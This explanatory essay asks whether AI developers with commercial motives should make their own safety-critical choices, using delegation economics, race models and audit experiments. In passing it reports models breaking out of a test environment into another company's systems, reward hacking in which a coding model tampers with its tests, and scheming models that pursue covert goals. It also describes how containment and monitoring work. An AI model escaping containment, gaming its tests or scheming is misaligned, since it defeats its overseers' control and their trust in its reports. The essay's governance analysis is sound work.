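# Should AI developers with commercial motives decide their own safety-critical design choices?

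## The decisions at stake and who makes them now

A decision about how to build, train or test an artificial intelligence (AI) system is safety-critical if it changes the chance of serious harm. For example, before a company trains a model more capable than its last one, someone has to decide whether the model can access the internet during training, who will monitor it, and how much of the training will go towards making it behave as people intend. More protection usually makes training slower and more expensive. At the leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, employees make most of these decisions, and the companies earn their money from the finished models.

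OpenAI faced such a decision in the summer of 2026. In July its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, and in August its staff concluded that an unreleased model called Astra might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks without human help. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned run until smaller ones gave more evidence of good behaviour. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company's own internal policy had committed it to pausing at that level of danger, and it had never before paused development over safety.

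### Containment, value learning and monitoring

Containment means technical limits on what an AI system can reach or affect. The usual tool is a sandbox, a closed computing environment where a model can run programs without touching anything outside. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the company's current barriers in November 2026, and *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, described them in detail. A sandbox narrows the model's permissions, a virtual machine separates the job from the computer it runs on, and a network boundary cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. If one barrier fails, the others should still hold.

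A value-learning component is any part of training meant to make a system pursue what people want. Much of this happens in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. When no simple test can capture what people want, developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict human judgments and supply the score. Graders make mistakes, and a model can learn to exploit them, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a coding model scored on passing tests may learn to tamper with the tests. Alignment is the broader work of making a system behave as intended. In August, OpenAI said it would apply its main alignment methods at more stages of training, with better reward models and more practice at being honest about what the model has done.

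Monitoring works alongside both. OpenAI's current version begins with small detectors that inspect the model's internal activity each time it produces a token (a fragment of text). They pass anything suspicious to slower, more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and tool use. When a critical boundary has likely been breached, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the work if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

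Containment limits the damage a misbehaving model can do, while value learning makes misbehaviour less likely. A developer that doubts one can partly rely on the other. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI holds that alignment alone cannot yet prevent harm at the research stage, so it relies on containment and monitoring at that stage. Once staff or customers use a model, it needs access to the outside world, and safety depends more on alignment.

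### The choices across a model's life, and their costs

**Training.** The developer chooses whether a run has internet access, how strongly to isolate the programs the model writes, how much of its activity to monitor and how much alignment training to include. An isolated model cannot practise on live websites, which makes some useful skills harder to teach. Monitoring takes computing power. OpenAI put it at roughly 20% of the computing used to run the monitored models, with wide variation between jobs. The company also wrote that its stricter security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Alignment work also takes staff time, because people must check the training data and repair faulty graders.

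**Internal testing.** Giving a model real tools and a realistic network makes a test of its hacking ability more informative but also more dangerous. The choices are which tools testers may give the model, how to isolate the test environment, and what to do about tests that fall short of the standard. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company was restricting network and tool access for its stronger models, monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, and pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements. Axios' *Exclusive: OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that the pause could delay any release.

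**Internal use.** Employees use a model for real work before customers see it. At OpenAI, a model at this stage can access the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code, according to 日本時事新聞. The developer decides which tests the model must pass before it leaves the sandbox, what it may access afterwards, and which actions need a second check. Caution reduces the company's own productivity. In July 2026 OpenAI said that internal use of a new model had exposed failures that earlier tests had missed, and that it had suspended access while it built better monitoring. *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes an employee's remark that the company had taken down "a well loved system" and sacrificed "internal acceleration" to do so.

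**Release.** The remaining choices are when to release a model, to whom, with what filters against misuse, and after how much outside testing. OpenAI limits some of its strongest cybersecurity and biology capabilities to vetted users. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic have offered models to selected partners first. Each of these measures delays or reduces sales, and a filter strict enough to stop attackers will also block some legitimate users.

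The order of these stages matters because a safeguard protects only once it is in place. A filter added at release can block a customer's request for help with a weapon, but it can't stop a model from reaching the internet during training. The model that did most of the damage in the July break-in was a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) had already described a related danger, which can occur entirely before any customer has access. A company might use a model to automate its own AI research without knowing that the model was scheming, meaning that it was covertly pursuing goals its makers never intended.

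Research can even be the riskier setting. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI gave three reasons for its stricter controls there. The models have not yet finished their safety training. Experiments can be larger than anything a customer would run, and in one case 10,000 agents worked together on a famous mathematical problem about fluid flow. A training run also produces huge numbers of actions that no one reads individually.

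A developer's written policy may nevertheless tie most of its duties to release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) is a safety framework, a published document that states which capabilities call for which safeguards. It has two capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the company promises stronger protection. At the lower threshold, "High", OpenAI promised not to deploy a model until it had sufficiently reduced the risk. It extended that promise to the development period, regardless of release plans, only at the higher threshold, "Critical". OpenAI later confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach "Critical" for cybersecurity.

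### Mixed motives

An organisation has mixed motives when it wants to be safe and also wants revenue, investment or a lead over rivals, and these aims can conflict. Having mixed motives does not imply bad faith. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* openly discusses balancing new capabilities against risk and "hard tradeoffs", and OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a November 2026 post, lists commercial competition as one of the perspectives from which the company views AI. A manager can also sincerely believe that the world is safer with a careful company in the lead. Such a manager would see speed as a safety measure, which makes it hard to tell, even from the inside, which motive settled a given decision.

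The pressure to move fast comes from customers, investors and competitors, and it compounds. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, described how a company that spends more on safety releases its models later, loses customers, and then risks losing the investors who pay for the next generation of computing. Direct evidence of what investors ask for is thin. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) relayed a report that some of Anthropic's backers wanted its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to tone down his warnings, but another backer told the outlet that the warnings were credible. This shows that shareholders disagree, but it is not much evidence about any particular design choice.

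Competition is better documented because the developers describe it themselves. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarizes a November post in which OpenAI argued that a lab can lose ground if it holds back alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by pressing on whatever the others do, although all would be better off if everyone held back. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of rival labs, including Amodei, asked the US government to help build the means to slow development if that became necessary.

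Commercial interest also gives developers reasons to be careful. A public failure damages a company's reputation, and businesses hesitate to build on a product they cannot trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counted users, investors and insurers among those who need reliable ways to check that promised safeguards exist. The threat of lawsuits also encourages care, though less so for the worst outcomes. A company that causes a catastrophe may owe far more than it can pay, and Thomas argued that developers will therefore discount the excess liability in advance. On this reasoning, the market rewards protection against failures that customers notice and survive, but does much less to prevent rare disasters that harm people who aren't customers.

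### Three arrangements and four powers

An internal safety team is a group of the developer's own staff who assess risk and advise on training and release or, in some companies, can block them. In an external review, people the developer does not employ assess its systems or practices. A regulatory trigger is a condition set in law that brings a duty into force, such as an amount of computing power, a capability or an incident. Some provisions of the European Union's AI Act already contain such triggers. A developer can be subject to all three at once.

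People debating who should decide often treat four separate powers as one: setting the standard, judging whether a system meets it, seeing the evidence, and stopping the work. The arrangements distribute these powers differently.

| Power | Internal safety team | External review | Regulatory trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the standard | The developer | The developer, an industry body or a government | The legislature or a regulator |
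| Judging whether the system meets it | The developer's staff and leaders | The reviewer | The regulator, or the developer subject to checks |
| Seeing the evidence | The developer's staff | The reviewer, as far as access goes | The regulator, as far as the law allows |
| Stopping the work | The developer's leaders | Usually still the developer | The regulator or a court, where the law provides for it |

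At OpenAI, all four powers sit inside the company. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the result. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a stronger internal check, calling for structured safety documents before any major reinforcement learning run continues. The company hopes these will one day amount to safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk used in aviation and nuclear power. According to 卜 in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a colleague outside the training team looks for flaws in the safety argument and writes a dissenting report, which the team must answer. The document then goes to a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. OpenAI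 was still putting these guidelines into practice when it published them. They make it easier to stop a run, but everyone with a veto still works for OpenAI.

External review lets outsiders judge a developer's safety decisions, but they can examine only what the developer lets them see. Brundage and colleagues found that most outside assessments rely on public information and public products. Reviewers who get confidential access usually do so through individual contracts, and the developer has considerable influence over the timing, scope and publication of their findings. Even a sound review may therefore address the wrong question or come too late. The same group proposed audits with much deeper access, covering training processes, internal use and how a company makes its safety decisions, but even these audits cannot prevent an unsafe decision unless someone has agreed to act on the findings.

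A legal trigger can move all four powers or only some of them. Thomas proposed an industry body that writes binding rules under a government agency, on the model of American securities regulation. In his example, a developer whose model scores above a set level on a test of biological risk must submit the results of further safety tests, and poor results block the release. If the company releases the model anyway, the body can suspend it and impose fines. The body sets the standard with the agency's approval, judges the results and holds the power to stop, but the developer still appears to run the tests and so produces the evidence. The trigger also operates before release, which would leave the training run to the company.

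### The case for leaving the choice to developers, and the case against

The first argument for letting developers decide is that they know more. The people who run a training job know what data went into it, how the graders work and which odd behaviours have appeared recently, and much of this knowledge is confidential or learned only through experience. Thomas, who argues for regulation, acknowledged that a government would have to hire the same expertise at salaries it can rarely pay. Developers can also act quickly. OpenAI began to rewrite its security requirements within weeks of the July break-in, and an alarm during training needs a response within minutes. Written rules are slower to change. Thomas judged that a framework fitted to one generation of models would need substantial revision for the next, and an outdated requirement can keep engineers working on a danger that has passed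 instead of a new one. Some developers also adopt internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements, as OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* provides. Finally, because outsiders know less, they could make worse decisions. Economists have studied this possibility formally as a problem of delegation, which means leaving a decision to a party that knows more but may want something different.

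The argument against letting developers decide starts from the fact that the developer gains from speed, while much of the harm from a serious failure would fall on people who had no part in the decision and, as Brundage and colleagues observed, have little ability to scrutinise or contest it. The developer therefore has reason to accept more risk than those people would, even if everyone in the company is honest. Its superior knowledge makes the problem harder, because outsiders cannot tell a well-founded decision to proceed from a convenient one. Brundage and colleagues noted that companies "checking their own homework" have a poor record in other industries. Competition adds to the difficulty, because a developer that would prefer to wait may expect its rivals to go ahead anyway. Some of the harms are also irreversible, so lawsuits and lessons learned afterwards would not repair them,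 and Thomas concluded that checks have to come before the dangerous step.

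## What formal models say about delegating to a biased expert

Economists have a standard model for calculating how large a developer's conflict of interest must be before it outweighs the developer's knowledge. Bengt Holmström set out the problem in *On The Theory of Delegation* (1984). Later economists have applied it to managers and government agencies, and it also applies to AI developers with little change.

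### One developer and one precaution

Suppose a developer is about to train a model, and someone must decide how strictly to isolate it. Let t be the level of precaution that would be best for the public, on a scale from 0, the least that any model of this kind would need, to 1, the most. Every value on the scale is equally likely. The developer has studied the model and knows t, but nobody outside the company does. Too little precaution risks an accident, and too much delays a useful product. If the precaution taken is a, the public's loss is (a − t)², so an error twice as large is four times as bad.

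The developer pays for the delay and would suffer only part of the harm, so it prefers a lower level, t − b, where b measures its bias. At b = 0 it wants the same level as the public, and at b = 0.2 it always wants a level one fifth of the scale lower. The regulator knows b but not t. The model also rules out fines and financial rewards, so the regulator can only choose who decides and within what limits.

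### Four arrangements and their losses

Under a fixed rule, the regulator ignores the developer and requires the same precaution for every model. The best such precaution is the midpoint, 1/2, and its average squared distance from t is 1/12, or about 0.083, whatever the developer's bias.

Under full delegation, the developer always chooses t − b, so the error is b and the loss is b². Delegation therefore produces a smaller loss than the fixed rule when b is below about 0.29, the square root of 1/12, which means a developer with a moderate bias does less damage than a regulator who knows nothing about the particular AI model.

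The regulator could instead ask the developer for t and then decide. If the regulator took the answer at face value, the developer would understate t by b. The regulator would learn to add b back, the developer would understate further, and exact figures would soon stop being informative. Crawford and Sobel (1982) show in *Strategic Information Transmission* that in equilibrium the expert reveals only which of several intervals contains the truth. At b = 0.2 there are two intervals, 0 to 0.9 and 0.9 to 1. The regulator responds to "below 0.9" with a precaution of 0.45 and to "above 0.9" with 0.95. A developer whose model needs exactly 0.9 would like 0.7, which is equally far from both responses. Below 0.9 it prefers the lower response and above 0.9 the higher one, so it has no reason to lie. A warning is credible because it leads to a much stricter precaution, which the developer would accept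 only for a very dangerous model.

Jain and Roy (2026), in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice*, give the loss from advice with N intervals as 1/(12N²) + (N² − 1)b²/3. Two intervals are possible only if the developer's bias b is below 1/4, and three only if it is below 1/12. Above 1/4, the developer's advice carries no information, so the regulator does no better than with the fixed rule. These figures are the best case for advice, because there is always another equilibrium in which the regulator ignores the developer's reports.

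Under a minimum standard, the regulator sets a floor f, and the developer may choose any precaution at or above it. The developer chooses f for models with t below f + b, because it would prefer to go lower, and t − b for the rest. Adding the losses from the two groups gives (f³ + b³)/3 + b²(1 − f − b), which is smallest at f = b. The models held to that floor have values of t between 0 and 2b, with an average of b, so the floor is right for them on average. The loss is then b² − 4b³/3, for b up to 1/2. When b is above 1/2, the regulator does best to leave the developer no freedom.

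| Arrangement | Expected loss | At b = 0.2 | At b = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 1/12 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Developer advises, regulator decides | 1/(12N²) + (N² − 1)b²/3 | 0.061 | 0.083 |
| Full delegation | b² | 0.040 | 0.160 |
| Minimum standard at b, freedom above it | b² − 4b³/3 | 0.029 | 0.075 |

The minimum standard has the lowest loss in both columns. Its lead over the fixed rule is wide at b = 0.2 and narrow at b = 0.4, where the minimum binds for four models in five. Full delegation is second at b = 0.2 and last at b = 0.4. Jain and Roy prove the corresponding result for a ceiling, because their expert leans towards too much and the developer leans towards too little. They show that no other predictable rule without payments does better in this setting. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) studies the problem more generally and finds that offering the expert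 a single unbroken range of choices is optimal when the two sides' preferences are close enough.

Delegation also beats advice whenever the expert's bias is small enough for advice to carry any information. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, showed more generally that an uninformed principal does better to hand over control than to ask for advice, as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the principal's uncertainty. He also found that keeping a veto usually makes the principal worse off unless the conflict is extreme. A developer that expects someone to second-guess its proposals will shape them to win approval, which makes them less informative. A regulator who can only approve or reject a developer's plan may therefore gain less from that power than one would expect.

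Developers can have reason to dislike being asked what they know. Melumad and Shibano (1991), in *Communication in Settings with No Transfers*, showed that when a decision maker and an informed party disagree enough, communication helps the decision maker and hurts the informed party. They suggested this might be why some parties try to avoid communicating.

### What an outside review would be worth

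If reviewers could discover t and a regulator could then impose it, the loss would fall to zero, so each figure in the table is the most that a review could reduce the loss under that arrangement. At b = 0.4, a perfect review reduces the loss by 0.160 if the developer would otherwise decide alone, but by only 0.075 if a well-chosen minimum standard is already in force. At b = 0.2, the reductions are 0.040 and 0.029. If the developer keeps the final decision and has no reason to change it, the same review does not reduce the loss at all.

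A rough review can provide much of this value. Suppose reviewers can tell only whether t is above or below 1/2. At b = 0.4, the regulator would then require 0.75 if t is above 1/2 and 0.25 if it is below, reducing the loss from 0.075 to 0.021. At b = 0.2, it would set a separate floor for each half, reducing the loss from 0.029 to 0.019. Doubling the developer's bias from 0.2 to 0.4 therefore makes the same information about five times as valuable.

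However, the reviewers must gather some information themselves. Jain and Roy also consider a neutral mediator, who hears the expert and passes a recommendation to the decision maker. Even the best mediator leaves a loss of b(1 − b)/3, which is 0.053 at b = 0.2 and 0.080 at b = 0.4. Both losses are slightly smaller than under direct advice but larger than under a minimum standard. An assessor who relies on the developer's account is in much the same position as this mediator.

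### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In the basic model, the same party has both. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior and a subordinate both look for information about possible projects, at least one of which would be very bad for the superior. A superior who has learned nothing therefore approves the subordinate's proposal rather than choose blindly, even knowing that it serves the subordinate's interests first.

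The superior becomes informed with probability E and the subordinate with probability e. When the superior is informed, she gets her own favourite project. When only the subordinate is informed, which happens with probability (1 − E)e, the superior approves the subordinate's favourite, which on average gives her only a fraction of the benefit. If managers properly investigate one proposal in ten, and their staff have done their research nine times in ten, the staff's favourite goes ahead in 81% of cases, even though the managers keep all their formal power.

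Overload and urgency shift real authority to subordinates, and AI developers face both. Senior leaders cannot study every training run, and an alarm that needs an answer within 30 minutes leaves little time for independent investigation. OpenAI's leadership can reject the safety group's advice, but the team that built a run and understands its results may control it in practice. A government with the legal power to halt training would be in the same position as that leadership if its officials had to rely on the developer to interpret the evidence.

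In this theory, closer oversight also weakens the subordinate's motive to investigate, because the reward for investigating is proportional to 1 − E, the chance that nobody overrules the result. Aghion and Tirole add that when interests differ sharply, subordinates may share less information with a superior who holds formal authority, because they fear how she will use it. A developer might likewise do fewer optional risk studies, or write less down, if each finding could delay a product. Rules that require particular tests and records would reduce this problem, provided someone outside the company can check them.

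### Why rewards pull effort away from safety

The bias b also has causes inside the company. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies workers who have several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure. Its leading example is paying teachers by their pupils' test scores, which may make them work harder on the tested skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure.

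When two tasks draw on the same limited attention, a worker divides effort between them only if an extra hour brings the same reward in each. If one task earns a bonus and the other earns nothing because nobody can measure it, the worker has reason to put every hour into the first. An employer who wants both done may do better to pay a fixed wage. In general, the harder one task is to measure, the weaker the incentives should be for tasks that compete with it.

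Much of AI development has this structure. Managers can measure benchmark scores, launch dates and revenue every week, but they cannot easily measure a small reduction in the chance of a disaster, because most years pass without one whether or not the risk has fallen. Bonuses tied to capability or sales will then draw attention away from safety even if no manager intends it.

Holmstrom and Milgrom derive two other remedies. An employer can give measurable tasks to one worker and hard-to-measure tasks to another, which is an economic argument for a separate internal safety team on different pay. The employer can also restrict competing activities directly, for example by forbidding staff to start a training run before someone has reviewed its containment. The theory also implies that if a law rewards a developer for passing one safety test, the developer may work on improving its score and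 neglect dangers the test does not cover.

### The limits of liability

The delegation model excludes payments, but courts can make companies pay for the harm they cause. If a developer expected to pay in full for every accident, it would choose t out of self-interest, and b would fall to zero. This incentive is too weak when the harm exceeds the company's assets, which lawyers call the judgment-proof problem. Suppose a company worth $50 billion could spend $100 million on a precaution that reduces the chance of a $500 billion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. The precaution would save the public $500 million on average but the company only $50 million, so the company would refuse it if it cared only about its own costs.

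Insurance does not automatically close the gap between the harm someone can cause and what they can pay. In *The judgment proof problem* (1986), the law professor Steven Shavell considered someone who could cause $100,000 of harm but would lose only $30,000 without insurance. For this person, 70% of the premium for full cover would pay for liability they would not otherwise bear, so even someone cautious may decide against buying it.

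Some people propose that governments require AI developers to carry insurance. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance as Solution to the Judgment-Proof Problem*, found that such requirements tend to improve care when insurers can observe how careful their customers are, and to weaken it when they cannot. To improve care, an insurer of AI developers would therefore need the information about training and containment that a regulator lacks. Shavell modelled individuals, though he expected many of the conclusions to hold for firms. In his model, parties with too few assets also take up dangerous activities too often and take too little care once they start. For an AI developer, taking up the activity would mean deciding to train a dangerous model.

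### How a race raises the bias

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled competitive pressure as a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI.

Each of n teams has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. When μ is large, differences in capability mostly decide the race. When μ is small, a team can gain a great deal by skimping on safety. The winner's system works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

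In the first case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All n teams choose the same safety level s, so each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/μ. It also loses ε/n, because disaster becomes more likely in the cases where it would have won anyway. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the loss, at s = μ/(en). If μ is at least en, they take full precautions.

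If each team knows only its own capability, x, its safety level is x/(en − e + 1), up to 1. Weaker teams take greater risks because they are further behind. If all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level is its margin over the second team divided by e, again up to 1. Any more caution would let the second team overtake it by taking risks. The table applies the resulting formulas to μ = 2.

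| Chance of disaster at μ = 2 | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All teams know every capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.45 |

Less enmity between teams always lowers the risk. Having fewer teams usually lowers it too. But when skill matters enough and each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can make the race safer, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team taking chances. The risk is higher when teams have information about capabilities than when they have none. An outside body that published how close each company was to a breakthrough could therefore intensify a race, although Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy makes it harder to build trust and reach agreements.

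The teams in this model suffer fully from any disaster they cause, and they still take risks. Making developers liable for harm would therefore not be enough to stop a race like this one, but a common rule could be. With five teams, e = 1 and no information, each team chooses s = 0.4 and has an expected payoff of 0.08. If a rule forced all of them to s = 1, each would still win one time in five, and its expected payoff would rise to 0.20. A company can therefore sincerely support a rule that binds everyone while declining to follow it alone.

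The model probably exaggerates the pressure in today's market. It has one contest with one winner, whereas real developers release new models repeatedly, share customers and can lose business after an accident. Its equations can't be used to estimate the probability of disaster realistically, because nobody has measured e or μ. They do show that b depends on how many rivals a developer has and how much it fears losing to them, so b can rise without any change in the people who run the company.

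### When the assumptions fail

**The developer may not know t.** New models can surprise their makers, as one of OpenAI's did in July 2026. If the developer has only an unbiased estimate of t, with an average squared error of v, the expected loss from full delegation is b² + v. At b = 0.2, delegation is better than the fixed rule only if v is below 0.043, so the developer's research must remove about half of the original uncertainty. Developers might easily meet that condition for familiar dangers but not for new kinds.

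The developer's work can also change t, since better alignment training may reduce the containment a model needs. Gerardi, Maestri and Monzon, in *Delegation with Endogenous States*, analysed an agent whose hidden effort affects the situation it later responds to. The principal must then set limits that account for both the agent's effort and the quality of its final choice. A developer has less reason to do safety research if the floor stays the same however much it does.

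**Too little precaution may be worse than too much.** Squared loss weights the two errors equally, but a company can reverse an unnecessary delay and may be unable to reverse a catastrophe. Suppose a shortfall harms the public four times as much as an excess of the same size. At b = 0.2 full delegation gives a loss of 0.160 and a fixed rule, set at 2/3, gives 0.148, which reverses their earlier ranking. The best floor doubles, from 0.2 to 0.4, and gives a loss of 0.096. At b = 0.4 the best floor is 2/3, and because the developer never wants to go higher, this floor has the same effect as the fixed rule. Full delegation gives a loss of 0.640, more than four times the rule's. The case for trusting a moderately biased developer therefore depends heavily on its mistakes being reversible.

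**Average loss may be the wrong measure.** A regulator facing a new technology may have no basis for treating every t as equally likely, and may care most about the worst case. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a principal who judges each rule by its largest possible loss. For b up to 1/2, no fixed set of permitted choices has a smaller worst-case loss than full delegation, which has a loss of b². The minimum standard loses its advantage because it still leaves an error of b for some models.

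Random rules do better. In one of their examples, translated to a developer that wants too little precaution, b = 1/2 and the regulator imposes a precaution of 3/4 with probability one third. Otherwise the developer may choose any level from 0 up. The largest expected loss falls from 0.25 to about 0.19. He and his colleagues also derive the best random rule, whose worst-case loss is 0.126 at b = 0.4, compared with 0.160 for full delegation. At b = 0.2 the difference almost disappears, with losses of 0.039 and 0.040. For the developer, this rule always permits one strict default and always forbids levels slightly below it. Sometimes it also permits a range of much lower levels, which appeals to the developer only when the model needs much less protection. The same rule remains optimal when the regulator knows only an upper limit on b, which is closer to the position of a real government. But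 the guarantee covers only the average loss over the regulator's random choice, which may be little comfort if a single failure is irreversible.

**The regulator may also be biased.** Officials may fear blame for an accident more than for a delay. If the regulator therefore prefers t + r, the best floor from its point of view is b + 2r. When r is half the developer's bias, that floor is 2b, and at b = 0.2 the public's loss is 0.040, the same as under full delegation. Overestimating b by mistake does the same damage. Underestimating b also hurts the public. With a true bias of 0.4 and a floor of 0.2, the loss is 0.088, slightly worse than under the fixed rule. A regulator that fully shared the developer's preferences would set a floor too low to ever constrain the developer.

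**The bias may change with outside conditions.** Jain and Roy study an expert whose conflict with the decision maker depends on conditions such as future demand. Their applications are manufacturing and public budgets, but the problem is familiar in AI. A forecast of strong demand makes a larger project more attractive to the expert, so the expert's advice becomes less credible just when the stakes rise. In their main example, a decision maker who relies on advice has an expected loss of 0.024, even after choosing optimally what to publish about demand. Committing beforehand to limits on the expert's choice cuts that loss by about 72%, to 0.007. In the basic model, the floor for an AI developer equals its bias, so the floor should rise when a rival's launch or a large investment makes delay more expensive. The developer will also press hardest to lower the floor then, which is a reason to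 fix the formula in advance.

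## Experiments on inspectors and auditors

The calculations above assumed that outside reviewers report what they find. But reviewers have their own interests, and the company under review often pays them. Experiments can show how much this matters, because researchers can change who pays or who inspects and keep everything else the same. If they choose at random which companies get the change, those companies and the others start out alike on average, so a later difference between them probably comes from the change. The most informative experiments concern factories, workplaces and accountants.

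### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered highly polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and reported to the plant and the state regulator. As safeguards, the rules barred an audit firm from serving a plant for more than three years in a row and let the regulator withdraw the certificate of any firm that filed false reports.

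*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000. Auditors could hardly have been taking all the required readings at that price.

Together with the regulator, the researchers tested a different system at 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly placed 233 plants in the new system for 2009 and 2010 and left 240 in the old one. The new system had four parts:

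- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

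Late in the second year, the engineers also made surprise visits to a sample of plants in the old system, whose auditors did not expect any checks. The auditors had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the engineers found that 59% did. About 73% of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'. The engineers would have found the same cluster if plants had been aiming to stay just below the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors in the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as legal.

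The new system reduced these false reports by about 80%. Some remained, since 39% of the auditors' particle readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers'. In 2010, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. These firms reported legal readings 18 percentage points less often under the new system, so the reform did more than attract honest firms. A stricter comparison, which subtracts the engineers' readings from those of the same firms, also suggests that false reporting fell, but it is too imprecise to be conclusive.

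Plants in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants in the old system (a standard deviation measures the usual spread of readings). A few extremely dirty plants in the old system contributed to this gap, and capping the highest 1% of readings roughly halves it. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and it came from the worst polluters. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

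The regulator's penalties explain this pattern. When pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in under 10% of cases. Above ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70%. Accurate audits therefore exposed mainly the dirtiest plants to these penalties, and those were the plants that reduced their pollution.

### Which part of the reform worked

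The new system combined random assignment of auditors, central payment and repeat checks, so the experiment measures their combined effect and cannot separate the effect of each. Duflo and colleagues argued that the parts depend on each other. Paying auditors from a central pool does little if plants can still shop for a lenient one, and an auditor who earns more but faces no checks can keep the extra money.

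Pay for accuracy is a partial exception, because it began a year later. Reported pollution in the new system had been falling, but it jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy payments started. This suggests that the payments had an effect of their own, provided nothing else changed at the same time. There is also tentative evidence that the repeat checks helped, because auditors in the old system reported more accurately after engineers had recently checked one of their plants.

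The Gujarat experiment gives only limited support to proposals, favoured by Brundage and colleagues, to make AI auditors financially independent of the companies they audit. It did not test a change in who paid the auditors separately from its other changes. It also lasted just two years, and Duflo and colleagues warned that the engineers might eventually start colluding with the auditors.

### Workplace inspections in California

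Government inspectors do not depend on fees from the companies they inspect, and they can enforce the rules. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) tested whether inspections reduce injuries and whether they lead to job losses, a common objection to them. Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, randomly selected firms in dangerous industries for inspection. The researchers compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar ones.

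"Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss" counted injuries from insurance claims instead of the firms' own safety logs. Inspectors often make firms keep better logs, so recorded injuries can rise after an inspection even if the workplace is no more dangerous. AI developers could likewise appear less safe after a review because they report more of their incidents.

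Levine (2012), in congressional testimony on the study, reported 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury costs at inspected firms. The decline lasted at least five years, the longest period the researchers examined. Their estimates for the businesses themselves were:

| Outcome | Estimated effect of inspection | Range consistent with the data (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | +2.7% | −0.5% to +5.8% |
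| Total payroll | +0.5% | −2.0% to +3.0% |
| Sales | +0.2% | −8.4% to +8.8% |

About 4.4% of inspected firms and 5.6% of the others closed during the study, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The data are compatible with only a tiny loss of employment, but they are compatible with a fall in sales of up to 8%.

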